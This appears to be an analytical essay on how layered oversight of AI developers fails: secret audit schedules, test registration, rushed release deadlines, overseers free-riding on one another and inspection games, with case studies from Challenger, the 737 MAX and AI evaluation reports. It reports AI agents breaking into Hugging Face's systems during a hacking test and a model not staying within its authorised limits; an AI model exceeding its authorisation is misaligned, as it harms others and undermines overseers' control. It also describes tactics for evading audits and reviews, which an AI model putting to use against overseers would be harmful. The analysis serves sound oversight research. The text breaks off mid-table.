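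Keeping the audit schedule secret deals with the coverage failure better. When the auditor chose four rounds at random and kept them private, it caught the firm in all 30 simulated runs, whether the firm always overstated or tried to guess the schedule. The firm can also make five estimates each round and report the highest, a tactic that resembles the ten tests. This overstated the measure by 0.045 on average, almost as much as the fixed overstatement of 0.05.

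The benchmark is synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the firm's tactics and most of the numbers to test particular weaknesses rather than fitting them to the behaviour of real platforms, so the results don't measure how often firms use these tactics. The auditor also knows the true value in every round it checks, which AI overseers seldom do. Game-theoretic models of audits try to predict which tactic a firm would prefer, but this simulation can't because it gives the firm no costs or profits.

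The simulation has only one auditor, but secret schedules could also make several auditors less likely to all miss the same misreport. Suppose a firm misreports in one of the 12 rounds without knowing which rounds the auditors will check. The firm escapes with probability 0.67 if three auditors all check the same four rounds, but with probability 0.30 if each auditor chooses its own four rounds at random.

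### Remedies applied to the ten tests

Random assignment helps if reviewers differ in how strict they are. Suppose nine out of ten reviewers would each miss a hazard with probability 0.2, and the tenth would miss it with probability 0.9. A developer that could choose would pick the tenth, while random assignment would lower the average miss probability from 0.9 to 0.27. But if the reviewers only read the result that the developer selected, the developer's chance of success in the ten-test example stays at 0.89, regardless of who assigns or pays the reviewers.

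Registering tests addresses that problem more directly. The developer would have to record each test before running it and report every result. Reviewers who saw all ten runs could require at least seven passes. An unsafe system would meet that requirement with probability about 0.0009, and a safe system that passes 90% of runs would meet it with probability 0.987. If three reviewers instead ran one test each, and any of them could stop the release, they would wrongly stop 27% of safe systems. Shared evidence can therefore be better than separate tests if nobody has selected it, although a flaw in the test itself would still mislead every reviewer.

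In medicine, a register of trials has helped reveal selective publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the journal articles that followed. The agency had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result. The agency judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive.

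AI tests would be harder to register reliably than drug trials, which involve patients, doctors and hospitals, because a developer can run many AI tests privately in a short time. Hidden practice runs would help a developer find a version that passes consistently while the hazard remains. They would not help if an unsafe system's results depended only on luck, because it would need to be lucky again in the registered test.

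Direct access lets reviewers run their own tests, but a developer may still choose which version to release. Suppose it submits ten unsafe versions to three reviewers, who test each one independently, and releases any that passes all three tests. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.992^10, or about 0.077, nearly ten times the 0.008 chance for a single version. Reviewers can allow for this only if they record every version they test, including those the developer withdraws. They also need some tests that the developer can't prepare for, such as the road tests that the researchers in West Virginia ran on the cars.

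## Release deadlines that shorten every review at once

Reviewers who run their own tests can still all miss the same hazard if none of them has enough time. A release date limits the time for every review due before it, so an earlier date can weaken several layers of oversight at once, even if nobody lobbies the reviewers or hides a result from them.

A release date may fall early by chance, perhaps because a trade fair takes place soon after the system is ready. A developer may also hurry to release before a rival. Or it may choose an early date, or refuse to move one, because reviewers will then have less time to find problems. The lost weeks do the same damage in all three cases, but the reason for the early date affects which systems get short reviews, and this determines whether a stochastic model can predict the joint misses.

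### How joint misses increase as reviews get shorter

Suppose a layer's chance of missing a hazard falls exponentially with review time, and each layer misses one hazard in ten after eight weeks. (All the figures in this section's model are invented.) After t weeks, the miss probability is

m(t) = 0.1^(t/8)

Each extra week cuts the remaining chance of a miss by about a quarter. If three layers have the same review time t and otherwise miss independently, all three miss with probability m(t)³.

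| Weeks for each review | One layer misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Cutting each review from eight weeks to two makes a miss by any one layer five to six times as likely, and a miss by all three layers 178 times as likely. Adding layers makes up poorly for the lost time, since it would take 12 layers with two weeks each to match three layers with eight.

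The exponential curve may overstate how much short reviews catch, because evaluators need time to prepare. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses with basic methods, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a test needs or repeat runs that failed. If evaluators spent the first week of every review preparing and found nothing in that time, and a layer still missed one hazard in ten after eight weeks, three layers with two weeks each would all miss a hazard with probability 0.37 instead of 0.178.

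### Which systems get the short reviews

Suppose one release in ten gets two-week reviews, the rest get eight, and the short reviews fall on safe and dangerous systems alike. The average joint miss probability is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.178 = 0.019

Each layer's average miss rate is about 0.146, so an analyst who assumed independence would put the probability that every layer misses at only 0.003. A stochastic model such as the binomial failure rate model can correct this by treating a rushed release as a shock after which each layer misses with probability 0.56. The estimate will hold next year if rushed releases are as common as they are now and still no more dangerous than other releases.

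If the rushed releases are the dangerous ones, the joint miss probability that matters is 0.178, more than nine times the average. Even a partial link between haste and danger can cause a large error. Suppose a tenth of systems contain a hazard, and developers rush half of those but only a tenth of the safe ones, so that they rush 14% of all releases. An analyst who knew this figure but assumed that rushing was random would predict a joint miss rate for hazardous systems of 0.026, when the true rate is 0.089.

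Competition fits a stochastic model only partly. A rival's release date doesn't depend on whether a developer's own system contains a hazard, so past races are some guide to future ones. But races may be closest for the most capable systems, which could also be the most dangerous. Competition can also cancel the benefit of a new safeguard. If three successive reviews share a fixed period of 24 weeks, each gets eight weeks. Adding a fourth review without moving the release date cuts each to six weeks, and the probability that every review misses a hazard stays at 0.001. An analyst who expected all four reviews to last eight weeks would have predicted 0.0001.

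### Schedule pressure before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, a rubber O-ring seal in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident devoted a chapter of its report to schedule pressure. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but nine flights in 1985 had already strained its resources. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. To prepare Challenger, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles.

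Many preparations had to happen in sequence, so a group that finished late made the next one start late. Crew training came last and absorbed the delays. Extra money and staff could help if a change came early, but not once it affected work that had to be done in order.

The pace also left little time to learn from earlier flights. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found O-ring erosion in that shuttle's boosters. The finding was available to a lower-level review the day before Challenger's launch, but it came too late for the formal process. AI developers that release systems in quick succession could have the same problem if they learn of an incident with one system after reviewers have finished assessing the next.

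Lack of time was only part of the failure. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recognised the danger, and the company first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Its managers then reversed the advice. The commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to tell them. The commission concluded that they would probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

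The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, and everyone with a key role in the decision denied under oath that there had been such pressure. NASA had set the flight rate itself, partly to meet commitments to customers and partly because President Reagan's 1982 space policy called for routine, cost-effective flights. This schedule pressure is closer to competitive pressure than to a deadline chosen to avoid scrutiny.

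NASA also faced a deadline set by the alignment of the planets. It was due to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986 with a booster called Centaur, and if it missed the alignment it would have to wait about a year. Officials granted several safety waivers and, in the rush, did not approve improvements already planned for a military version of the booster. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to make the two boosters safer. The timing of the alignment was independent of how safe Centaur was, as a stochastic model requires.

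### Pressure on the people who certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

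Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model. In 2012, to lower the programme's costs, it cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have caused new faults. Senior managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule.

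The FAA relied on some Boeing employees to check the aircraft on its behalf, although these checks could delay their employer's schedule. In November 2016, more than 520 members of this programme took part in an internal Boeing survey. Of the respondents, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who had experienced pressure said it had happened more than once. Respondents named schedule pressure and heavy workloads among the problems.

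In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% expected safety concerns to go unaddressed, 43% thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason staff did not report safety problems. Neither survey separates the effect of deadlines from other pressures, and the FAA survey came after the crashes, which may have affected the answers. Still, the Boeing survey is direct evidence that commercial pressure on a company can reach the people who are supposed to check its work.

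Boeing staff also made a decision that limited scrutiny of MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system instead, and one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing already knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Competition explains the tight schedule, but a model that treats deadlines as random would not predict that staff would seek less review for this particular system.

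The House committee did not show that schedule pressure alone caused the crashes. It found no evidence that production problems reported by a factory manager had contributed to either crash. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that competitive pressure never took priority over safety, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules.

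### How long AI evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for a later model, o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who called the change "reckless". These articles repeat the same report, so they don't confirm it independently.

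Evaluators have since begun to publish the terms they work under. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports a disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models' abilities in biology, that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

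If an evaluator with 20 business days missed one hazard in ten, the exponential curve would give a miss probability of 0.63 after four days, and three such evaluators would all miss the same hazard about a quarter of the time. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its assessment. If several evaluators respond to short deadlines by dropping the same slow tests, they will all miss any hazard that only those tests could find.

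Developers have ordinary reasons to prefer short evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* mentions that shorter evaluations make release dates easier to meet and take up less of the developer's staff time. Evaluators can't easily refuse a short schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

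Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, but it does not guarantee evaluators enough time with each new model.

### Races and pauses

According to the race argument, a developer might accept longer reviews if its rivals did the same, but would lose customers if it waited alone. The people who spoke to the Financial Times attributed OpenAI's shorter tests to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. If they are right, review times could shrink across the industry without any company wanting weaker oversight.

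Developers sometimes accept delays. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

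The shelved release is the strongest evidence against the idea that competition keeps companies from moving release dates, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch after its own tests found a problem. The training pauses are weaker evidence because they followed serious incidents, when continuing might have hurt the companies more than a delay. A pause in training also doesn't necessarily give outside reviewers more time. OpenAI began releasing Astra about two weeks after it announced the August pause, and SecureBio had only four business days to test the model.

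### Guaranteeing a minimum time

A mandatory waiting period would stop developers from shortening reviews below a set length. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one for companies using their own new models internally. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, then wait a fixed number of days before using it for anything except safety testing. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

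In the exponential model, three layers with 10 calendar days each would all miss with probability 0.29. With 90 days each, that would fall to about 0.00002. Real overseers are unlikely to be that reliable, because the model leaves out selected evidence and every other shared cause except time. A waiting period would achieve little if outside evaluators received access only in its last few days.

Evaluators who work inside a company could begin before a model is finished, so the time they have for testing would depend less on the release date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most outside evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems and have typically tested versions of a model remotely. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a business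 relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, which NPR called a potential conflict of interest.

### Signs that a deadline is meant to limit review

Short reviews at several companies are weak evidence of coordination, because competition alone could produce them. The evidence would be stronger if developers gave less review time to systems that had done badly in internal tests. An investigator would have to compare systems of similar commercial value, since the most capable systems may be both the most urgent to release and the most likely to raise concerns.

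The dates when evaluators received access would also help show whether haste explains the short reviews. Ordinary haste would probably shorten the developer's own work as well as the outside reviews. If a finished system sits unused for three weeks before evaluators receive it, haste is a poor explanation, although legal or security checks might account for the delay. The developer's response when the reason for the deadline disappears is another sign. For example, a company that was racing a rival should be more willing to grant an extension once the rival postpones its release.

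Documents and sworn testimony can provide more direct evidence of motive. The Challenger commission could question officials under oath, and the House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, including the minutes about MCAS. Private evaluators have no such powers, but they can publish when they asked for access, how much time the developer promised and how much they received. SecureBio's loss of one day could easily have been an accident, but repeated losses on the systems with the worst internal results would be much harder to explain as accidental.

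A regulator does not need to prove the motive before responding. In the earlier example, developers rushed half of the hazardous systems and a tenth of the safe ones, and 36% of rushed systems contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the others. That difference would justify a longer review of rushed systems even if every developer had hurried for ordinary commercial reasons.

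## How overseers respond to one another

Overseers can miss the same hazard even when nobody lobbies them, hides evidence or rushes them. How carefully each overseer chooses to check may depend on who else is checking, so adding an overseer can make the existing ones less careful.

### From spare engines to overlapping agencies

The argument for overlapping public bodies was based on engineering. The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing he had experienced as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are highly redundant, and argued that government could benefit from redundancy too.

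The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. According to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), the probability of failure falls exponentially as designers add redundancy. In an extract reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argues that overlap also helps an organisation detect its own errors, which it could not do with the absolute minimum number of parts. A sole AI evaluator has the same problem, because no other reviewer can find what it missed.

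Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in formal models in 1985. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, says this line of work treats overlap as insurance against random failures in individual agencies. Some legal scholars have since made a similar case for overlapping welfare programmes. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, explains their reasoning that food stamps and a tax credit for low earners both relieve poverty, and that each should succeed or fail independently of the other.

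That assumption is doubtful if the staff of one agency know that another is doing the same job.

### Agencies that choose how hard to work

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, treats the agencies' behaviour as a choice. A political principal, such as a legislature, first decides how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies, whose goals may differ from the principal's, then choose their policies or their level of effort. When choosing the number of agencies, the principal has to anticipate how they will respond to each other.

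A much simpler example than Ting's model illustrates the main results. (All figures for overseers in this section are invented.) An agency that catches a fraction a of hazards pays an effort cost of a²/2, and it values each hazard caught, by any agency, at v. On its own, it gains most by choosing a = v. If a second agency catches a fraction b, the first agency's effort matters only for the hazards that the second one misses, so it chooses

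a = v × (1 − b)

Once the agencies have chosen their effort, their mistakes are independent. A reluctant agency has v = 0.2, and a committed one has v = 0.9.

| Agencies doing the task | Each agency's miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reluctant | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two reluctant | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Three reluctant | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| One committed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two committed | 0.53 | 0.28 |
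| One committed, one reluctant | 0.12 and 0.98 | 0.12 |

Redundancy helps when agencies are reluctant. Each makes slightly less effort when others join, but it was doing so little alone that the extra attempts outweigh the loss. This fits Ting's findings that redundancy can help a principal whose preferences differ from the agencies', and that it helps less if even one agency wants roughly what the principal wants. A committed agency working alone misses one hazard in ten, and adding a reluctant one makes the result slightly worse. Two committed agencies do much worse than one because each relies on the other. In this example, two identical agencies do better than one only if v is below about 0.62.

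The example covers agencies that care too little, but not agencies that want the hazard to get through. The latter would make no effort in this setting, no matter how many of them the principal appointed.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when free-riding outweighs the benefit of another checker. Each of n checkers chooses a miss rate m to minimise

(chance of a hazard) × (chance that all n miss it) × B + c(m)

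where B is the penalty that every checker suffers after a joint miss and c(m) is the cost of checking well enough to achieve m. Cheng shows that each checker's miss rate always rises with n. The joint miss rate falls only if

m × c″(m) / |c′(m)| > 1

The condition requires that a 1% rise in a checker's miss rate reduce the marginal cost of checking by more than 1%. Slackening then soon stops saving much effort, so checkers don't slacken far. In the agency example, the left-hand side is m/(1 − m), which is greater than 1 only if each agency misses more than half of all hazards. Two committed agencies each miss slightly more than half, so adding a third would lower the joint miss rate slightly, from 0.28 to 0.26, which is still far higher than the miss rate of one committed agency working alone.

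These results depend on the agencies sharing blame for missed hazards. If each committed agency were blamed for every hazard it missed, even if the other caught it, each would still miss one in ten, and together they would miss one in a hundred. Knowing what each had missed would require comparing their findings, which is possible only if both examine the same systems and neither sees the other's results first.

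Ting also finds that a principal may not need redundancy if it can take the task away from an agency. A government that could easily replace its AI evaluator might get good work from just one. But an evaluator worried about losing the job would also have a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes, and there would be no second evaluator to find them.

Perhaps nobody chose the number of agencies. Doran reports that more than a dozen American federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and attributes much of this kind of overlap to congressional committees that create programmes to protect or extend their own jurisdiction. If overlapping AI oversight arises in the same way, there is no reason to expect it to have the number of overseers that would catch the most hazards.

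### Three ways that more guards can mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could reduce security in three ways.

Extra guards can introduce a common-mode failure, also called a common-cause failure. Sagan compared them to extra engines on a plane. A plane with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its engines to separate failures, but more likely to have an engine fire that destroys the whole plane. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers.

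Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the job. Psychologists have found a similar bystander effect in experiments on emergencies, where people are less likely to help if others are present.

The last danger is overcompensation. Managers who feel safer may take on more risk, for example by running more hazardous facilities.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasised these dangers, but also drew a distinction that helps to explain the first of them. Some related failures have a common external cause, such as a flood, while others are induced, where one part's failure makes another fail. For example, each extra generator is one more machine that could catch fire and burn the rest.

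Evaluators who share a confidential set of test questions run a similar risk. If one of them leaks the questions into a model's training data, even by accident, the model may pass every evaluator's test while the hazard remains. In the table below, each evaluator has a 2% chance of causing a leak, after which all of them miss the hazard. Without a leak, each independently has a 10% chance of missing it.

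| Evaluators | Chance of a leak | Miss rate p of each | β | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.118 | – | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.136 | 0.29 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.153 | 0.38 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.170 | 0.46 | 0.078 |

Adding a second evaluator more than halves the joint miss rate, but adding a third raises it again. Giving each evaluator a separate test set would remove this problem, because a leak from one evaluator would then affect only that evaluator's test.

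Shirking is harder to identify from results alone. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because workers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that nobody caught the error partly because so many were checking. He may be right, but the reviewers would also have missed it if they had all relied on the same faulty drawing.

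An overseer can also have a sensible reason to check less when another overseer is reliable. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and an evaluator catches 90% of dangerous systems without raising false alarms. After a clean report, the chance that a system is dangerous is only about 1%. A regulator with many other duties might fully examine a system only if that chance was above 2%. It would then miss every dangerous system that the evaluator missed, and the joint miss rate would be 0.1. If the regulator always examined systems and independently caught 90% of the dangerous ones, the joint miss rate would be 0.01.

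Overcompensation can increase harm even when the overseers work just as well as before. In the earlier example, where p and β were both 0.1, a third layer lowered the joint miss rate from 0.0181 to 0.0107. If developers felt safe enough to submit 200 hazardous systems instead of 100, the expected number that got through would rise from 1.8 to 2.1.

### How strong the effects have to be

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards are not like independent machine parts. He added more ways a larger force could do worse. A site might make its existing guards work longer hours, hire recruits after weaker background checks, or hold down pay to cover the cost. But he argued that these possibilities show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that adding guards would bring little benefit.

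Bunn mainly objects to how strong Sagan made the effects. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn replaced the fixed loss with a proportional one, and also tried a case in which guards become more effective as their numbers grow. The table shows the chance that at least one guard performs well under each assumption.

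| Guards | Each new guard costs the others 15 points | Each costs 15% | Each costs 5% | Starts at 10%, each adds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Bunn considers proportional losses more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't find that effectiveness disappears after a handful of guards. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because managers have rarely had to test their guards' effectiveness and could be wrong about it.

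He also had evidence for the last column. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be outgunned. They might fight if they had enough colleagues to win. Similarly, a small AI regulator might hesitate to block a powerful company's release alone, but might block it if two other bodies had raised the same concern. In that case, an additional overseer would lower the first one's miss rate, since finding a hazard and not acting on it also counts as a miss.

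Larger groups can protect against disloyal members too. Bunn points out that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, while one among 20 makes little difference. A bigger force can also require that nobody perform a critical task alone.

### A simulation of Sagan's three dangers

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to examine whether each danger would reduce security. In a conference version of the study, the simulation starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. Managers hire until they believe security is adequate, but their perception lags several months behind events.

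The common-mode failure made the policy backfire. Managers could properly supervise only ten guards, and the assumed chance of infiltration rose twentyfold once the force was 20% larger than that. Security improved at first, then fell before reaching the target. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which made infiltration even more likely. Security stayed much higher when managers' capacity to supervise grew with the force.

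Shirking alone did not cause a lasting fall in security, provided hiring continued, but it wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Under the assumed figures, going from 10 guards to 12 cuts their combined strength from 10 to 8.4, so a government that could afford only two more guards would have done better to hire none. It takes 17 or 18 guards to bring the combined strength back to 10.

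Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself either. When managers saw security fall, they used their hazardous facilities less, which slightly reduced the effect of infiltration. But whenever security seemed good, they opened more facilities, until the system was again close to its limits. Weaker attackers delayed the eventual fall but did not prevent it.

The simulation shows that these mechanisms can produce such results, but not that they do at real sites, because Ghaffarzadegan had to assume the strength of each effect. Its numbers also don't transfer to overseers, because guards' strength adds up in a fight, whereas one overseer who catches a hazard and acts on it may be enough to stop it.

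### Competition between credit rating agencies

Credit ratings provide evidence from real certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined mortgages and other loans into structured debt, which they divided into slices with different levels of risk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch rated the slices, and many investors took the top rating, AAA, to mean that default was very unlikely. If the agencies had worked independently, debt approved by two of them should have been safer than debt approved by only one.

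Studies of this question disagree. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if banks had shopped around and used only the most favourable opinion. But in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. They also found that an agency tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions.

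The two studies measured different outcomes, and downgrades are decisions by the agencies. The study of defaults doesn't prove that a second rating made debt riskier, because ratings weren't assigned at random. Banks may have sought two ratings for debt that was riskier in ways the agencies did not recognise. The adjustments are stronger evidence that the agencies responded to each other, because they are measured against the output of an agency's own model.

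In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch became a serious third competitor and its share of the corporate bond market grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting default. In oversight terms, adding a layer came with a higher p for the existing layers.

The agencies competed for customers who could go elsewhere, so these findings apply most directly to AI evaluators that developers can choose between. A regulator with legal power to stop a release has no customers to lose, although it might still free-ride on other overseers' work.

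### Parameters that depend on the number of layers

The beta-factor formula can allow for these responses if p and β have separate values for each number of layers, n:

P(joint miss) ≈ β_n × p_n + ((1 − β_n) × p_n)^n

In the earlier example, where β and p were both 0.1, a large enough rise in β cancelled the benefit of a third layer. The benefit also disappears if β stays at 0.1 and p rises above about 0.154, or if both rise to 0.13.

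An analyst who measured p before the extra layer was added could misread the result. In the agency example, one committed agency had a miss rate of 0.10, and two had a joint miss rate of 0.28. A higher β alone can't explain that increase, since the formula never gives a joint miss rate above p. If the agencies' behavior had changed less, the analyst might find a β that fits and conclude that they share a flawed test, when they have in fact become less careful. Giving them different tests would then help little.

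Bunn's proposal for testing guards suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. He recommended mock attacks, designed by people independent of the guards, to measure how performance changes with the size of the force. In a test of AI oversight with planted hazards, an independent team could randomly tell some reviewers that they are the only check and others that two more reviews will follow. If the reviewers who believe they are alone miss fewer hazards, the others are probably relying on later reviews. If both groups miss the same hazards equally often, a shared blind spot is more likely. Bunn warns that guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual, so the reviewers shouldn't know which systems contain planted hazards.

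## Games between a developer and its overseers

How carefully overseers check also affects what developers try to get past them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, covers both the overseers' choices and the developers'. To describe a situation as a game, an analyst lists the players, their possible moves, the payoff each receives from every combination of moves, and what each knows when choosing. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

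Stochastic models leave out how attackers adapt to defences. For example, if American post offices had publicly installed equipment to sterilise letters containing anthrax, attackers might have switched to couriers (Bier, Cox and Azaiez, 2009, *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*). Game-theoretic analysis still requires reliability models, because its payoffs depend on how likely each attack is to succeed against each defence.

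### Inspection games

An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who must follow a rule but could gain by breaking it. Suppose a developer knows that its system has a hazard and can either fix it or violate the rules by releasing the system anyway. An inspection subtracts 5 from the overseer's payoff and always finds the hazard in time. All payoffs and detection rates in this section are invented unless they come from a named model. The table gives the overseer's payoff first and the developer's second.

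| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | −5, 0 | −5, −100 |
| Overseer doesn't inspect | 0, 0 | −50, 20 |

In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the overseer always inspected, the developer would always comply, and the overseer could then save money by not inspecting. But if the overseer never inspected, the developer would always violate the rules. The overseer inspects one time in six, so the developer's expected gain from a violation (5/6 × 20) equals its expected penalty (1/6 × 100). The developer violates the rules one time in ten, so the overseer's expected loss from not inspecting (0.1 × 50) equals the cost of an inspection.

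Raising the penalty in this game from 100 to 380 increases the share of systems released with a hazard from 8.3% to 9.5%. The overseer inspects less often, because under the heavier penalty it needs to inspect only one time in 20 to cancel the developer's gain from a violation. The developer still violates one time in ten, because that rate depends on the overseer's costs rather than on the penalty.

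According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), Dresher and Kuhn introduced inspection games in the early 1960s to study how the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) lists later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as, ideally, an inspection scheme that leads the inspectee to obey the rules.

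Nuclear safeguards are the best-known application. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) calls the IAEA's safeguards effective if legal behaviour is the state's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if they achieve this at the lowest cost. By this definition, an effective inspectorate might never catch anyone, so few detected violations could mean either that inspections deter violations or that they miss them.

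### How much detection deters a violation

Let g be the developer's gain from an undetected violation and F its loss from a detected one, with compliance worth 0. Krieger and Avenhaus give a state the same three outcomes. If D is the probability that at least one layer detects the violation and acts on it, the expected payoff from violating is

(1 − D) × g − D × F

Violation does not pay if this is zero or less, which means that

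D ≥ g / (g + F)

With g = 20 and F = 100, D must reach 20/120, or 0.167.

Three weak layers can together deter a violation that each would probably miss. Suppose each layer detects only 10% of violations because the developer has tried to hide them, whereas the layers in earlier examples caught 90% of ordinary hazards. With one layer, D is 0.1 and violating is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so the developer violates. With three independent layers, D is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 and violating is worth −12.5, so the developer complies.

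This protection depends on the layers' independence. Suppose that with probability c all three reach the same result, as if only one had looked, and that otherwise they work independently. Then

D = 0.1 × c + 0.271 × (1 − c)

D falls below 0.167 once the dependence c exceeds 0.61. If c rises from 0.60 to 0.62, the probability that all three layers miss a violation rises only from 0.832 to 0.835, but that is enough to make the developer switch from complying to violating.

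Real developers' gains would differ, so the switch would be more gradual. The next table assumes their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 50, while the penalty stays at 100.

| Chance c of a shared result | Detection probability D | Largest gain that D deters | Developers who violate | Developers who violate undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
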